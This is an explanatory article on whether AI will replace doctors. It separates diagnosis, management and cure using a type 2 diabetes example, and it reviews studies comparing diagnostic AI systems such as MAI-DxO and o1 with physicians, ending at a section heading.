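# Will AI replace doctors? Diagnosis, treatment and cure as separate questions

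## Three questions in one, and the tasks that make up a doctor's work

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that does work that used to need a trained person's judgment, such as reading scans, suggesting diagnoses, recommending drugs or looking for new ones. Many of the newer systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and carry on conversations. Physicians, economists and AI developers give very different answers about whether such systems will replace doctors. This is partly because they disagree about facts, but much of the difference comes from answering different questions: whether AI can do what doctors do, whether the world would then employ fewer doctors, and whether AI can cure the diseases doctors treat.

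### One patient with type 2 diabetes

Suppose a 50-year-old woman feels well, but a routine blood test shows an HbA1c of 7.0%. HbA1c measures how much glucose has attached to the haemoglobin in her red blood cells, so it reflects her blood sugar over the past two or three months. The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) sets the threshold for diabetes at 6.5% and requires two abnormal results to diagnose a person without symptoms. Her repeat test shows 6.8%, so she has diabetes.

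Her doctor still has to work out which type of diabetes she has. In type 1, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. In type 2, which is far more common, those cells fail gradually, and the body often responds poorly to the insulin they do make. Doctors can confuse the two, and the American Diabetes Association warns that up to 40% of adults with new type 1 are misdiagnosed. Suppose her antibody test for type 1 is negative and everything else fits type 2. The doctor now has a diagnosis, meaning an answer to which condition explains the patient's symptoms and test results.

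Management comes next, which means deciding whether she needs tests, treatment, follow-up or waiting. It begins with a target, and experts disagree on what that should be. *Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Type 2 Diabetes* reports that the American Diabetes Association recommends an HbA1c below 7.0% for most adults, while two American endocrinology bodies prefer 6.5% where a patient can reach it safely. The stricter target lowers the risk of damage to small blood vessels but can cause more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. Most patients start on metformin, an old and cheap drug, and add another if they miss the target after three months. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis of the relative benefit*, which compares two drugs with one, reports that metformin alone fails in 40% to 60% of cases.

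There is no single right drug to add. *Type 2 diabetes and the cardio–renal–metabolic syndrome*, another review, bases the choice on her risk of complications and, if that is low, on whether she wants to lose weight. For patients who also have kidney disease, the *Caring for Australians and New Zealanders with kidney Impairment guidelines commentary* adds the patient's preference, the price and what the local pharmacy can get. The choice has to be revisited because the insulin-producing cells tend to keep failing, so patients often need more treatment over time. All of this is control, which means keeping a disease in check with continuing treatment, without ending it. Type 2 diabetes is a chronic disease, one that lasts for years and needs continuing care. *Oral small-molecule GLP-1RA safiglipron versus dapagliflozin in type 2 diabetes*, a report of a drug trial, estimates that 589 million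 adults worldwide have diabetes, more than 90% of them type 2.

A cure would end the disease lastingly, without further treatment. Her doctor can't offer that. The nearest thing is remission, which Riddle, Cefalu and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus Report*, defined as an HbA1c below 6.5% at least three months after the patient stops all glucose-lowering drugs. This expert panel advised against the word "cure" for type 2 diabetes because it suggests that everything is back to normal and that the patient needs no more check-ups, when treatment rarely normalises the underlying faults completely. Of ten specialists interviewed for *Goals of cure*, two found the word appropriate, four opposed it and four were ambivalent.

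The panel's caution looks right, because most people who went into remission in DiRECT, a British trial, later got their diabetes back. The trial put patients on an 830-calorie formula diet for 12 weeks and then helped them keep the weight off. The University of Glasgow's *Diet intervention links longer remissions of type 2 diabetes and improved health* (2024) reports remission in 46% of them at one year, 36% at two, and 13% of those with data at five. The rate starts lower in routine care, at 27% for early participants in the English health service's version of the programme, according to Diabetes on the Net. These are good results for a diet, and the trial patients who had it were also admitted to hospital less than half as often.

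Doctors diagnose and manage type 2 diabetes every working day, but no amount of skill at either would cure it. When the American Diabetes Association released its 2026 standards of care, its chief executive spoke of continuing "to push toward a cure". The search for a cure is a different kind of work, done mostly in laboratories and clinical trials.

### Task, job and disease

A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan or choosing a drug. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. "AI will replace doctors" and "AI will cure disease" together contain three separate claims. The first is that AI can do a task, which researchers can test by measuring its performance. The second is that AI can replace the job, which depends on the whole set of tasks and on what hospitals, regulators and patients will accept. The third is that AI can eliminate a disease, which depends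 on biology and on whether anybody finds a treatment that works.

AI can do some of a doctor's tasks well without being able to replace the doctor. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who has founded AI companies, told the New York Times reporter Kolata (2026), in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, that AI is "already outpacing what physicians can do" in reasoning and diagnosis. Even if he is right, patients still need someone to examine them, agree a plan with them and sign for it. Radiologists are the standard example, because AI learned their central task early but has not replaced them. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski et al., 2026) also distinguishes automating a task from replacing a physician. That distinction still holds, although the review's account of AI's abilities is dated because it covers literature only up to September 2025.

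Replacing doctors would not cure the disease either. If an AI system did everything a diabetes specialist does, at no cost and without mistakes, the woman with an HbA1c of 7.0% would get a faster diagnosis. She would probably also get better blood sugar control, because the system would not forget to add the second drug. But she would still have type 2 diabetes, because the AI would have the same treatments to choose from as a human doctor.

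Conversely, doctors can lose their work because a disease disappears, even when no machine can do their tasks. Ariel and Balicer (2026), in *92 million jobs will disappear. Will AI replace doctors?*, recall the tuberculosis physicians of Davos in the Swiss Alps. Antibiotics left them without patients, and their sanatoriums became hotels.

These claims are related, since an AI that could not read a blood test would be unlikely to replace a doctor. But evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the next, and readers can learn almost nothing about cures from a headline about a diagnostic benchmark.

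### Twenty-two tasks

*Enabling doctor-centric medical AI with LLMs through workflow-aligned tasks and benchmarks* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable list of 22 tasks in a doctor's work, from before the diagnosis to after the treatment. The researchers worked with 16 medical experts to identify the tasks, and built DoctorFLAN, a Chinese dataset for training and testing LLMs as assistants to doctors.

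| Phase | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Before diagnosis (1) | Triage, here meaning sending the patient to the right department |
| Diagnosis (10) | Suggesting follow-up questions; information about a symptom; information about a disease; initial diagnosis; case summary; differential diagnosis; choosing the next examinations; interpreting test results; definitive diagnosis; grading severity |
| Treatment (9) | Emergency advice; treatment plan; information about a drug; medication advice; analysis of complications; adjusting treatment; judging whether surgery is necessary; surgical plan; explaining an operation to the patient beforehand |
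| After treatment (2) | Health guidance; follow-up plan |

A differential diagnosis, in the diagnosis row, is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a case.

The researchers then asked doctors at 13 large hospitals to score each task from 1 to 5 for how much an LLM's help would improve their efficiency, and got 71 usable replies. Most tasks scored above 4. Triage, case summaries, drug information and explaining operations scored especially high, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the work being repetitive (summaries, explanations), relatively low in medical risk (triage) or heavy on information (drugs). Almost half of the doctors (46.5%) already used LLMs in clinical work, and 48.5% reported incorrect answers. The models the researchers tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, are long out of date, and the list of tasks has held up better than the scores.

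The list is slanted towards language tasks, though, because the experts were looking for things a language model might help with. It includes "surgical plan" but not surgery, and it leaves out listening to a chest, feeling an abdomen, putting in a drip and telling a family that the treatment has failed. Some entries are closer to questions a doctor might look up in a reference book than to work a patient would recognise. The doctors could propose additions, and no proposal came from more than five of them, but they had little reason to bring up palpation in a survey about LLM assistance. Anyone who takes the 22 tasks for the whole job will overestimate how much of it AI can do.

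### What makes a task easy or hard to automate

Obuchowicz and colleagues expect AI to approach a physician's level where inputs come in a standard form, training data are plentiful, conditions stay stable and the result is objectively measurable. These conditions generally hold for reading a mammogram but not for a first visit to a family doctor. Seven features of a task largely determine how well it suits AI.

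One is whether the inputs are already digital. Lee Schwamm, a neurologist at Yale, gave Kolata the example of a patient who woke up dizzy, with a "dead" arm and trouble speaking. "Dizzy" may mean faint or that the room is spinning. The arm may be numb or weak, and a patient may call a partly paralysed arm numb and yet feel a pin. Schwamm objects that AI works only from the data it gets and "has no way to extract that information itself". This is partly doubtful, since a chatbot can ask what the patient means by "dizzy". But nobody can record whether the patient feels a pin, which decides the case, until somebody pricks the arm.

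It also matters whether anyone can check the answer, and how soon. Two HbA1c results above 6.5% confirm diabetes, and a developer can score a model against thousands of such cases. According to Princeton's summary of a talk by the economist Luis Garicano, AI quickly gets good enough at jobs built from "clean, verifiable tasks", and the price of the work collapses unless demand, regulation or a preference for human service protects it. Choosing a drug is harder to score, because nobody sees what the other drug would have done. Feedback is also slower. HbA1c takes about three months to fully reflect a change of treatment, and Riddle and colleagues recommend waiting at least six months before judging a change of lifestyle. DiRECT took five years to show how few of the early remissions would last.

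Physical contact is the most obvious obstacle, and software alone can't overcome it. The patient's own values are a subtler one. How strict her blood sugar target should be depends partly on how she weighs a distant risk to her eyes against a nearer risk of passing out at the wheel. Doctors can't look this up either and have to ask her, which an AI system can do as well as a person can, perhaps with more time to listen. But because the answer depends on her values, there is no single correct one that a developer could use to train and grade the system.

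Tasks also differ in how much harm an error can do. If a doctor mistakes type 1 diabetes for type 2, the patient may go without the insulin she needs to live, whereas a triage system that sends her to the wrong department mostly wastes her time. High stakes are a reason for caution with a new system, but once good comparisons exist, they are also a reason to prefer whichever of doctor or machine makes fewer mistakes.

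Legal authority is the last, and unlike the rest, it can be changed by a legislature without any change in the technology. Aristidou points out in *Reconfiguring work* (2026) that in radiology, the human specialist in most jurisdictions remains legally responsible for the accuracy of the diagnosis and for validating the report, whatever the software can do. Autonomous AI, meaning a system whose decision takes effect without a clinician approving that case, needs legal permission as well as skill, and people disagree about whether it should get that permission.

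The table rates four kinds of medical work on the features. The ratings are rough judgments. "Easy" marks a feature that helps automation, and "hard" marks one that hinders it.

| Feature | Diagnosis | Management | Procedures | Search for cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital inputs | Easy for tests and scans, hard where someone must examine the patient | Mixed: the record is digital, the patient's circumstances often aren't | Mixed: cameras supply images, touch is harder to capture | Mixed: databases hold molecules and genes, but only experiments show what a drug does in a body |
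| Checkable answer | Mostly easy: a later test or tissue sample often settles it | Hard: several plans may be defensible | Mixed: the result is often visible, the quality of the technique less so | Easy in the end: a trial shows whether the disease goes away |
| Quick feedback | Mixed: hours to months | Hard: months to years | Mostly easy: often minutes to days | Hard: years |
| Physical contact | Mixed | Easy: little of it | Hard: contact is the task | Mixed: laboratory work and trial participants |
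| Patient's values | Easy: they matter little | Hard: they help set the goal | Mixed: they matter before the operation more than during it | Easy, until there is a treatment to offer |
| Cost of error | Hard: a missed disease goes untreated | Mixed: a doctor can often change the drug in time | Hard: some damage is permanent | Easy at the computer, hard once people take the drug |
| Legal authority | Hard: a clinician usually signs | Hard: prescribing needs a licence | Hard: operating needs one too | Mixed: anyone may look for a drug, but regulators decide who may sell it |

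Diagnosis is the most promising of the four tasks for AI. The law accounts for more of what holds AI back there than it does in procedures, where the main obstacle is the manual work. In the search for cures, AI faces almost no obstacles in the computer work, because guessing at molecules needs no licence and a wrong guess harms nobody. The delay comes later, when someone has to give the drug to people and wait for the results.

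### How far saved time can stretch

If AI completely takes over some of these tasks, the same doctors can see more patients. A doctor who works H hours and spends h hours on each patient can see H/h patients. If AI takes over a share s of the work, each patient needs only h(1 − s) hours of the doctor's time, so the doctor can see H/(h(1 − s)) patients, which is 1/(1 − s) times as many as before.

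With s = 0.4, the factor is 1.67. A doctor who saw 20 patients in an eight-hour day spent 24 minutes on each. If AI takes over 9.6 of those minutes, 14.4 remain, and the doctor can see 33 patients a day. Even an AI that did its 40% instantly and better than any human would leave the doctor 14.4 minutes of work per patient. Better AI can save many more lives within that 40%, but it has to take over other tasks before the doctor can see more patients. Computer engineers call the same formula Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it is sped up.

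The curve rises slowly at first and then very steeply. The factor goes from 1.67 to 2 as s rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but from 5 to 10 as s rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was describing the steep end of this curve in May 2026 when he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay on how to forecast jobs, the economist Joshua Gans replies that the work might shrink instead. By the same formula, if the number of patients stays the same, s = 0.4 means that six doctors can do the work of ten. Which outcome occurs depends on how much more care people want when it is easier to get.

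The factor is an upper limit, and real clinics will mostly fall below it, partly because checking the AI's work takes time. If the doctor in the example spends a tenth of the old 24 minutes on checking, the factor falls from 1.67 to 1/(1 − 0.4 + 0.1), or 1.43, which means about 29 patients.

Estimating s is difficult because it is a share of hours, while most published figures on AI and jobs count tasks. An AI system that could do 11 of the 22 tasks in DoctorFLAN might cover a tenth of a doctor's day or most of it, depending on which 11 they are and how long the doctor spends on work the list leaves out. Gans asks researchers to pair task scores with measurements of how workers spend their time before and after AI arrives. Without such measurements, it is unclear what "AI can do 40% of a doctor's job" would mean for the number of patients.

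### Why a job is more than a list of tasks

The arithmetic also assumes that a hospital can hand over one task without changing the rest of the work. Aristidou thinks this is often untrue in clinics. O*NET, an American database of occupations that many forecasters use, divides a radiologist's work into 30 separate tasks. But when hospitals gave AI even one narrow task, outlining the organs at risk, it also changed who was responsible for the outline, how staff coordinated and how work was divided between professions. The evidence is thin, consisting of two conference papers that Aristidou co-wrote, but the mechanism is familiar from offices that adopt new software.

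Economists have tried to model this objection. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps and examines where the AI-ready ones fall. If they are adjacent, AI can do several before handing over to a person once. If they alternate with human steps, a person has to take over each time, and the handovers can use up much of the gain. AI can therefore affect two jobs very differently even if they have the same share of AI-ready steps. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a critical look at the usual forecasting measures, accepts this point and concludes that scores which treat tasks as independent will misidentify which jobs are at risk.

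A harsher version appears in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026). Picture a task made of five actions, four of which AI can do perfectly (score 1) and one of which it can't do at all for physical or legal reasons (score 0). The average is 0.8, which sounds nearly automatic. The paper's rule is to give the task the score of its worst action:

A(task) = min A(action) = 0

The minimum across a task's steps is the right rule for judging whether AI can do the task unattended. In prescribing, for example, an AI system may choose the drug and the dose and write the explanation, but the patient still gets nothing until someone with a licence signs. The minimum is badly misleading, however, as a measure of hours saved. If the signature takes 20 seconds, the doctor is still needed but has been spared nearly the whole task.

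It is also unclear what doctors would do with the spare minutes. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a worker whose routine tasks are automated puts the time into her remaining tasks and does them better. Such a doctor would still see 20 patients for 24 minutes each, but she would spend all 24 minutes examining and talking to them, and they might be much better off. In the model, the usual scores overstate how many workers AI displaces if tasks depend on one another for their value. The model also shows that pay can rise under partial automation. It is theoretical, however, and doesn't measure how strongly a doctor's tasks depend on each other.

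Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, make that the central question. They argue that employers hire for jobs, and that the effect of AI depends on how much is lost when a job is split up. AI can take a task out of a weak bundle, which narrows the job, but the tasks in a strong bundle can't go to different workers without loss, so AI helps the person doing the job instead of replacing them. According to Princeton's summary of the talk, bundles hold together when tasks must be coordinated, when doing one task teaches the worker something useful for another, or when nobody can measure the results separately. At least the last two apply to the diabetes visit. A doctor who has just heard how the patient eats and works may know which drug she would stop taking without telling anyone. And if her HbA1c is still high in three months, it takes further investigation to find out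 whether the diagnosis was wrong, the drug was wrong or she never took it.

But people decide how these tasks are bundled, and they can change the arrangement. John Pandolfino, a reflux specialist at Northwestern University, told Kolata that he built a chatbot to question his patients before they reach him. Those with worrying symptoms see him at once, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant calls the others within a week. He now sees fewer patients. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how the Chinese check-up chain iKang reorganised its image reading around AI and ended up needing fewer radiologists. Both cases are consistent with the objection that the organisation of the work matters as much as the list of tasks, but they show that doctors can't count on it to protect them. A manager who sorts patients or images differently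 can raise s considerably without any improvement in the AI.

Trainees have traditionally learned clinical judgment through routine work, and Aristidou warns that those who miss it may lack the expertise to supervise AI systems when they are senior. She argues that hospitals should deliberately have trainees keep doing some tasks that AI could do.

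## Diagnosis: how AI systems reach one and how they compare with doctors

Researchers have been writing programs to diagnose patients since the 1950s. Many early programs used tables of probabilities, such as how often people with a certain kidney disease have a certain symptom. Experts had to supply these numbers, which was one of the main reasons the programs didn't spread, according to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). LLMs learn the same connections from medical text, so experts don't have to enter them. Several LLMs have now diagnosed test cases better than generalist doctors, but the size of their lead depends heavily on which cases were chosen and what the doctors could look up.

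### From a case description to a ranked list

An LLM writes its answer in pieces, each about the length of a short word. For each piece, it calculates how likely each possible continuation is, given all the text so far, and picks one of the likely ones. If the text is a patient's case followed by a request for a differential diagnosis, the likely continuations are names of diseases. After a case with fever, a new heart murmur and bacteria in the blood, "endocarditis" (an infection of the heart's inner lining) is a likely continuation, because textbooks and case reports mention it alongside these findings. The disease that fits best tends to come first, and each later entry also depends on the entries already written.

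Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 write a long working text before they answer. In it they can list possible diagnoses, return to a finding that the leading one doesn't explain, and reorder the list. The working text feeds into every later prediction, so a blood count that made no difference at first can still change the answer. This process seems to improve diagnosis. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave o1-preview, an early reasoning model, 70 difficult cases that other researchers had used to test GPT-4, which doesn't write a working text first. The list from o1-preview contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of the cases, against 72.9% for GPT-4. The two models differ in other ways too, so the working text may not account for the whole difference.

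Ideally, the ranking would follow Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to change a probability when new evidence comes in:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a test result is in people with the disease as in people without it. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then gets a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying her odds by 8 gives 8 to 4, which is a probability of 67%.

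An LLM doesn't normally do this sum. It produces the order of its list, and any percentages beside the diseases, by the same piece-by-piece prediction as the rest of its text. Clinicians aren't reliable at it either. In one study, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants estimated probabilities before and after a test in five primary care cases, and experts worked out reference values from the medical literature. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview and GPT-4, and the models' estimates varied much less than the clinicians'. For suspected cardiac ischaemia, where the heart muscle gets too little blood, o1-preview came much closer than the clinicians to the reference probability after the test.

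### Sequential diagnosis in MAI-DxO

Most tests of medical AI use vignettes, written patient cases that are also used to test clinicians. A vignette usually provides all the information at once, including the result of the decisive blood test, but in a clinic much of the skill is in choosing which test to order. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft therefore built SDBench, a benchmark in which the doctor or AI being tested must request and pay for each piece of information.

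SDBench uses 304 consecutive teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The player starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and antibiotics haven't helped. The player can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

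A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the whole case file and releases only what the player asks for. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work", so the player has to name a specific test. If the published case doesn't mention that test, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. The researchers had first tried the answer "Not Available", but players could tell from it that they were on the wrong track. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

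Each round of questions counts as a doctor's visit and costs $300, and each test costs what a large American health system charged for it in 2023. A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient would then get much the same treatment as with a perfect answer.

MAI-DxO, short for MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, is Microsoft's own player. It makes one LLM act out a panel of five doctors, and a round goes like this:

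1. "Dr. Hypothesis" updates a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and their probabilities.
2. "Dr. Test-Chooser" proposes up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
3. "Dr. Challenger" argues against the favourite and looks for a test that could refute it.
4. "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would do as well.
5. "Dr. Checklist" makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel isn't contradicting itself.
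6. The panel agrees to ask, test or diagnose. It may diagnose only when its certainty is above a set threshold. Otherwise the gatekeeper's reply goes into the next round.

In one version, a separate model call also keeps a running total of the cost, and the panel can cancel a test after receiving its price.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and spent $3,431 without reaching the right diagnosis. The panel considered in the first round that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

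Over all 304 cases, though, the panel reduced o3's costs more than it improved its accuracy. Alone, o3 got 78.6% of cases right at an average cost of $7,850 per case. With the panel and no budget limit, it got 81.9% right at $4,735, but the gain in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. With the panel and a tight budget, it still got 79.9% right at $2,396. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average improvement was 11 percentage points. A good procedure apparently makes up for part of what a weaker model lacks, while it helps a stronger model mainly by limiting the tests it orders.

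### The preprint of 2025 and the paper of 2026

Nori and colleagues first published these results as a preprint, before a journal's reviewers had checked them. In the best-known comparison, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly, compared with 19.9% for 21 American and British doctors, the best of whom got 41% right. Seventeen of the doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and their median experience was 12 years.

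The 85.5% came from the most thorough setting, in which several panels worked on a case independently and another chose among their answers. That cost $7,184 per case, against $2,963 for the doctors. The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI's figure covers all 304. The AI tended to do better on the newest cases than on the whole set, so this mismatch didn't favour it. Its good results on the newest cases also make it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the answers, since the journal published most of those cases after the models' training data ended.

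The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system still asks about the history and physical examination first, then orders tests based on the answers. The doctors' test conditions changed more. The South Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives separate results for generalists with and without reference works, and for a second set of cases from emergency departments.

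| | Preprint, 2025 | *Science*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying models | o3 for the main results | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best |
| MAI-DxO, journal cases | 85.5% at its most thorough, 79.9% on a tight budget | 83% |
| Generalists without reference works | 19.9% | 22% |
| Generalists with textbooks and web search | Not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | Not tested | 80% |
| Doctors, emergency cases | Not tested | 47% |

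Doctors who could look things up scored 14 points higher, which cut MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47. The ban on reference works therefore accounted for less than a quarter of the original lead.

The names of the models come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), which also attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models, amplified by Microsoft's panel. This agrees with the preprint's results for o3. The estimated cost of diagnosis fell to a half or a third, but IT之家 compares it with the doctors' cost, while 박 compares it with that of existing systems. The preprint reports savings of about 20% against doctors and 70% against o3 working alone, so a saving of two thirds is more plausible as a comparison with other AI.

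### Six experiments and 76 emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues tested the o1 models in six experiments and compared them with hundreds of doctors. Five of the experiments used written cases. o1-preview was given 143 of the *New England Journal*'s puzzles, each with the whole case provided from the start. It included the correct diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. It was also asked which test to order next in 136 of the cases, and it chose the right one in 87.5% and an unhelpful one in 1.5%.

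In another experiment, two doctors graded written answers to 20 teaching cases on how well they explained their reasoning. o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, senior doctors on 28 of 80 and trainees on 16 of 72. But o1-preview was not significantly better than the doctors at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses for the same cases, which matters more to patients than well-explained reasoning. These are dangerous conditions that a doctor has to rule out even when they are unlikely.

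Six further vignettes have never been made public, so that nobody can learn the answers in advance. On these, the median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for doctors using their usual reference works. With so few cases, the difference just missed statistical significance.

In the management experiment, doctors and AI models had to decide what to do next for five patients, using cases and a marking scheme that 25 experts had helped develop. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for doctors who could use GPT-4, and 34% for doctors with their usual resources. The lead is large, but it rests on only five cases. The results also show how quickly such comparisons go out of date, since o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4.

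The sixth experiment used 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model o1, the older GPT-4o and two senior internal medicine doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points: triage, when staff decide how urgent a case is; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care. All four worked from the unedited text in the hospital's records. Two other senior doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how many lists contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one. The numbers of patients are calculated from the published percentages.

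| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The AI's lead over the better doctor was largest at the first two stages, when the records contain the least information. By admission it had shrunk to two patients. The researchers found significant differences at the first two stages but not at the third. Reporting the scores with decimals also overstates their precision, because the two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time. The scorers could hardly have favoured either side on purpose, because when asked whether a list came from a person or a machine, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

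David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, was not involved in the study. He calls the technology "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time" in The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*. The results support "quite accurate", but readiness depends on things that a second opinion on 76 sets of records can't measure. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

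### Actors, hospital records and newer models

None of these experiments required talking to a patient. Tu and colleagues tested that skill in a study published in *Nature* in 2025, using AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's conversational system for diagnosis. Actors playing patients in 159 scenarios consulted both AMIE and primary care doctors by text chat, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. The researchers also assessed the quality of the conversation, including empathy, which SDBench does not measure.

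Ferber and colleagues described MIRA in *Nature* in 2026. MIRA is an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, and it comes from the group of Jakob Nikolas Kather, a professor of clinical AI in Dresden. It worked through hospital records, which are closer to hospital work than the journal cases are. An AI system's lead over doctors should be smaller on such records, because no editor has picked the patients for being puzzling.

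Newer models have since overtaken most of the ones in these studies. In a September preprint, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 150 artificial primary care cases in Polish. They compared eight doctors in Poland (five specialists and three trainees), four general-purpose LLMs, and Doctorina, a medical system that runs on top of LLMs. Each had to question a simulated patient before answering. The study comes from Doctorina's maker.

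| | Main diagnosis correct | Main diagnosis or an accepted alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 85.0% |

Every AI system beat the doctors at naming the main diagnosis. On the more lenient measure, which also accepts other diagnoses from the reference answer, the doctors beat two of the four general-purpose models. So part of the AI systems' lead on ordinary primary care cases may come from choosing the same main diagnosis as the reference answer, and less of it from avoiding plainly wrong answers. But reviewers marked the general-purpose models separately from the doctors, so small differences between those models and the doctors are unreliable.

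These systems are also less consistent than a single score suggests. When the researchers ran Doctorina twice on the same 150 cases, in 22 cases it got the main diagnosis right in one run and wrong in the other, so a patient could get a different answer by asking again. In eight cases all five AI systems missed the main diagnosis, and in seven of those every doctor who tried the case missed it too. Some of these cases may have no clear answer, which would make a perfect score impossible.

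### How fair the comparisons are

One objection is that the cases are too neat. Before a journal prints a case, clinicians remove the irrelevant details, so those that remain usually matter. Brodeur and colleagues accept that such cases may make AI look better than it is. Scores also depend on how researchers turn a case into a test. GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the *New England Journal* cases in SDBench. In *DxDirector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from a vague complaint in everyday words, and the same model scored only 30.8% on cases from the same journal. Nkansah and colleagues cite earlier work in which general-purpose LLMs did worse than doctors on cases from real patient data, and worse still when they had to gather the information step by step.

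The Boston experiment largely answers this objection. It used randomly selected patients and records as messy as hospital records usually are, and no journal had published the answers. The AI still led at triage, though by only 12 to 17 points. The emergency cases in the *Science* paper on MAI-DxO support the same conclusion, since IT之家 describes them as common reasons for visiting an American emergency department. They come from MIMIC-IV-ED, an anonymised collection of records also from Beth Israel Deaconess. Results from two hospitals would be stronger evidence, because a model that happens to suit the way one hospital's staff write notes could do well in both of these tests.

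Another problem is that the doctors in the preprint on MAI-DxO couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague. The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The later version shows how much reference works help, but nobody has measured how much a colleague would. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would normally refer the patient to a cancer specialist, and no specialist teams took part. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. That depends on the care available to the patient. The team is the right comparison in a hospital with every specialty, but a lone generalist is more realistic if the nearest specialist is a day's drive away, and the AI's lead over the lone generalist is large. The Boston experiment doesn't settle the question, because its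 two doctors also gave their opinions alone.

Text chat also put the doctors in the AMIE study at a disadvantage. Doctors rarely interview strangers by typing, and they could not hear the patient's voice or see their face or how they walked, while AMIE could work as it always does. The Boston experiment avoids this problem because its doctors only had to read records, which they do every day. Text chat is still the right test of how well a chatbot serves people who type their symptoms into it at home.

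For primary care, the shortage of healthy patients in these studies is probably their most serious weakness. Nori and colleagues point out that no patient in SDBench is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the benchmark can't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in someone who has none. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people who visit a family doctor have a dangerous illness. An AI system that catches nine of them and wrongly suspects the illness in 5% of the others will flag about 59 people, about 50 of them wrongly. The system's usefulness would depend on whether that false alarm rate was 1% or 20%, and these studies don't measure it.

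The Boston data don't help here, because all 76 patients were eventually admitted, so the sample excluded people whom the emergency room sent home. The scoring also gave a list of five diagnoses full credit if one was exactly right. In a clinic, each of the other four might lead to a scan, a biopsy or a week of anxious waiting.

Brodeur and colleagues add that in an emergency room, naming the disease often matters less than deciding how urgent the case is, what to do at once and whether the patient can go home. A doctor who can't tell a kidney infection from appendicitis may still be right to keep the patient in the hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish what happens to patients. According to 박, Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess have begun a study with real patients.

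### What somebody still has to do in person

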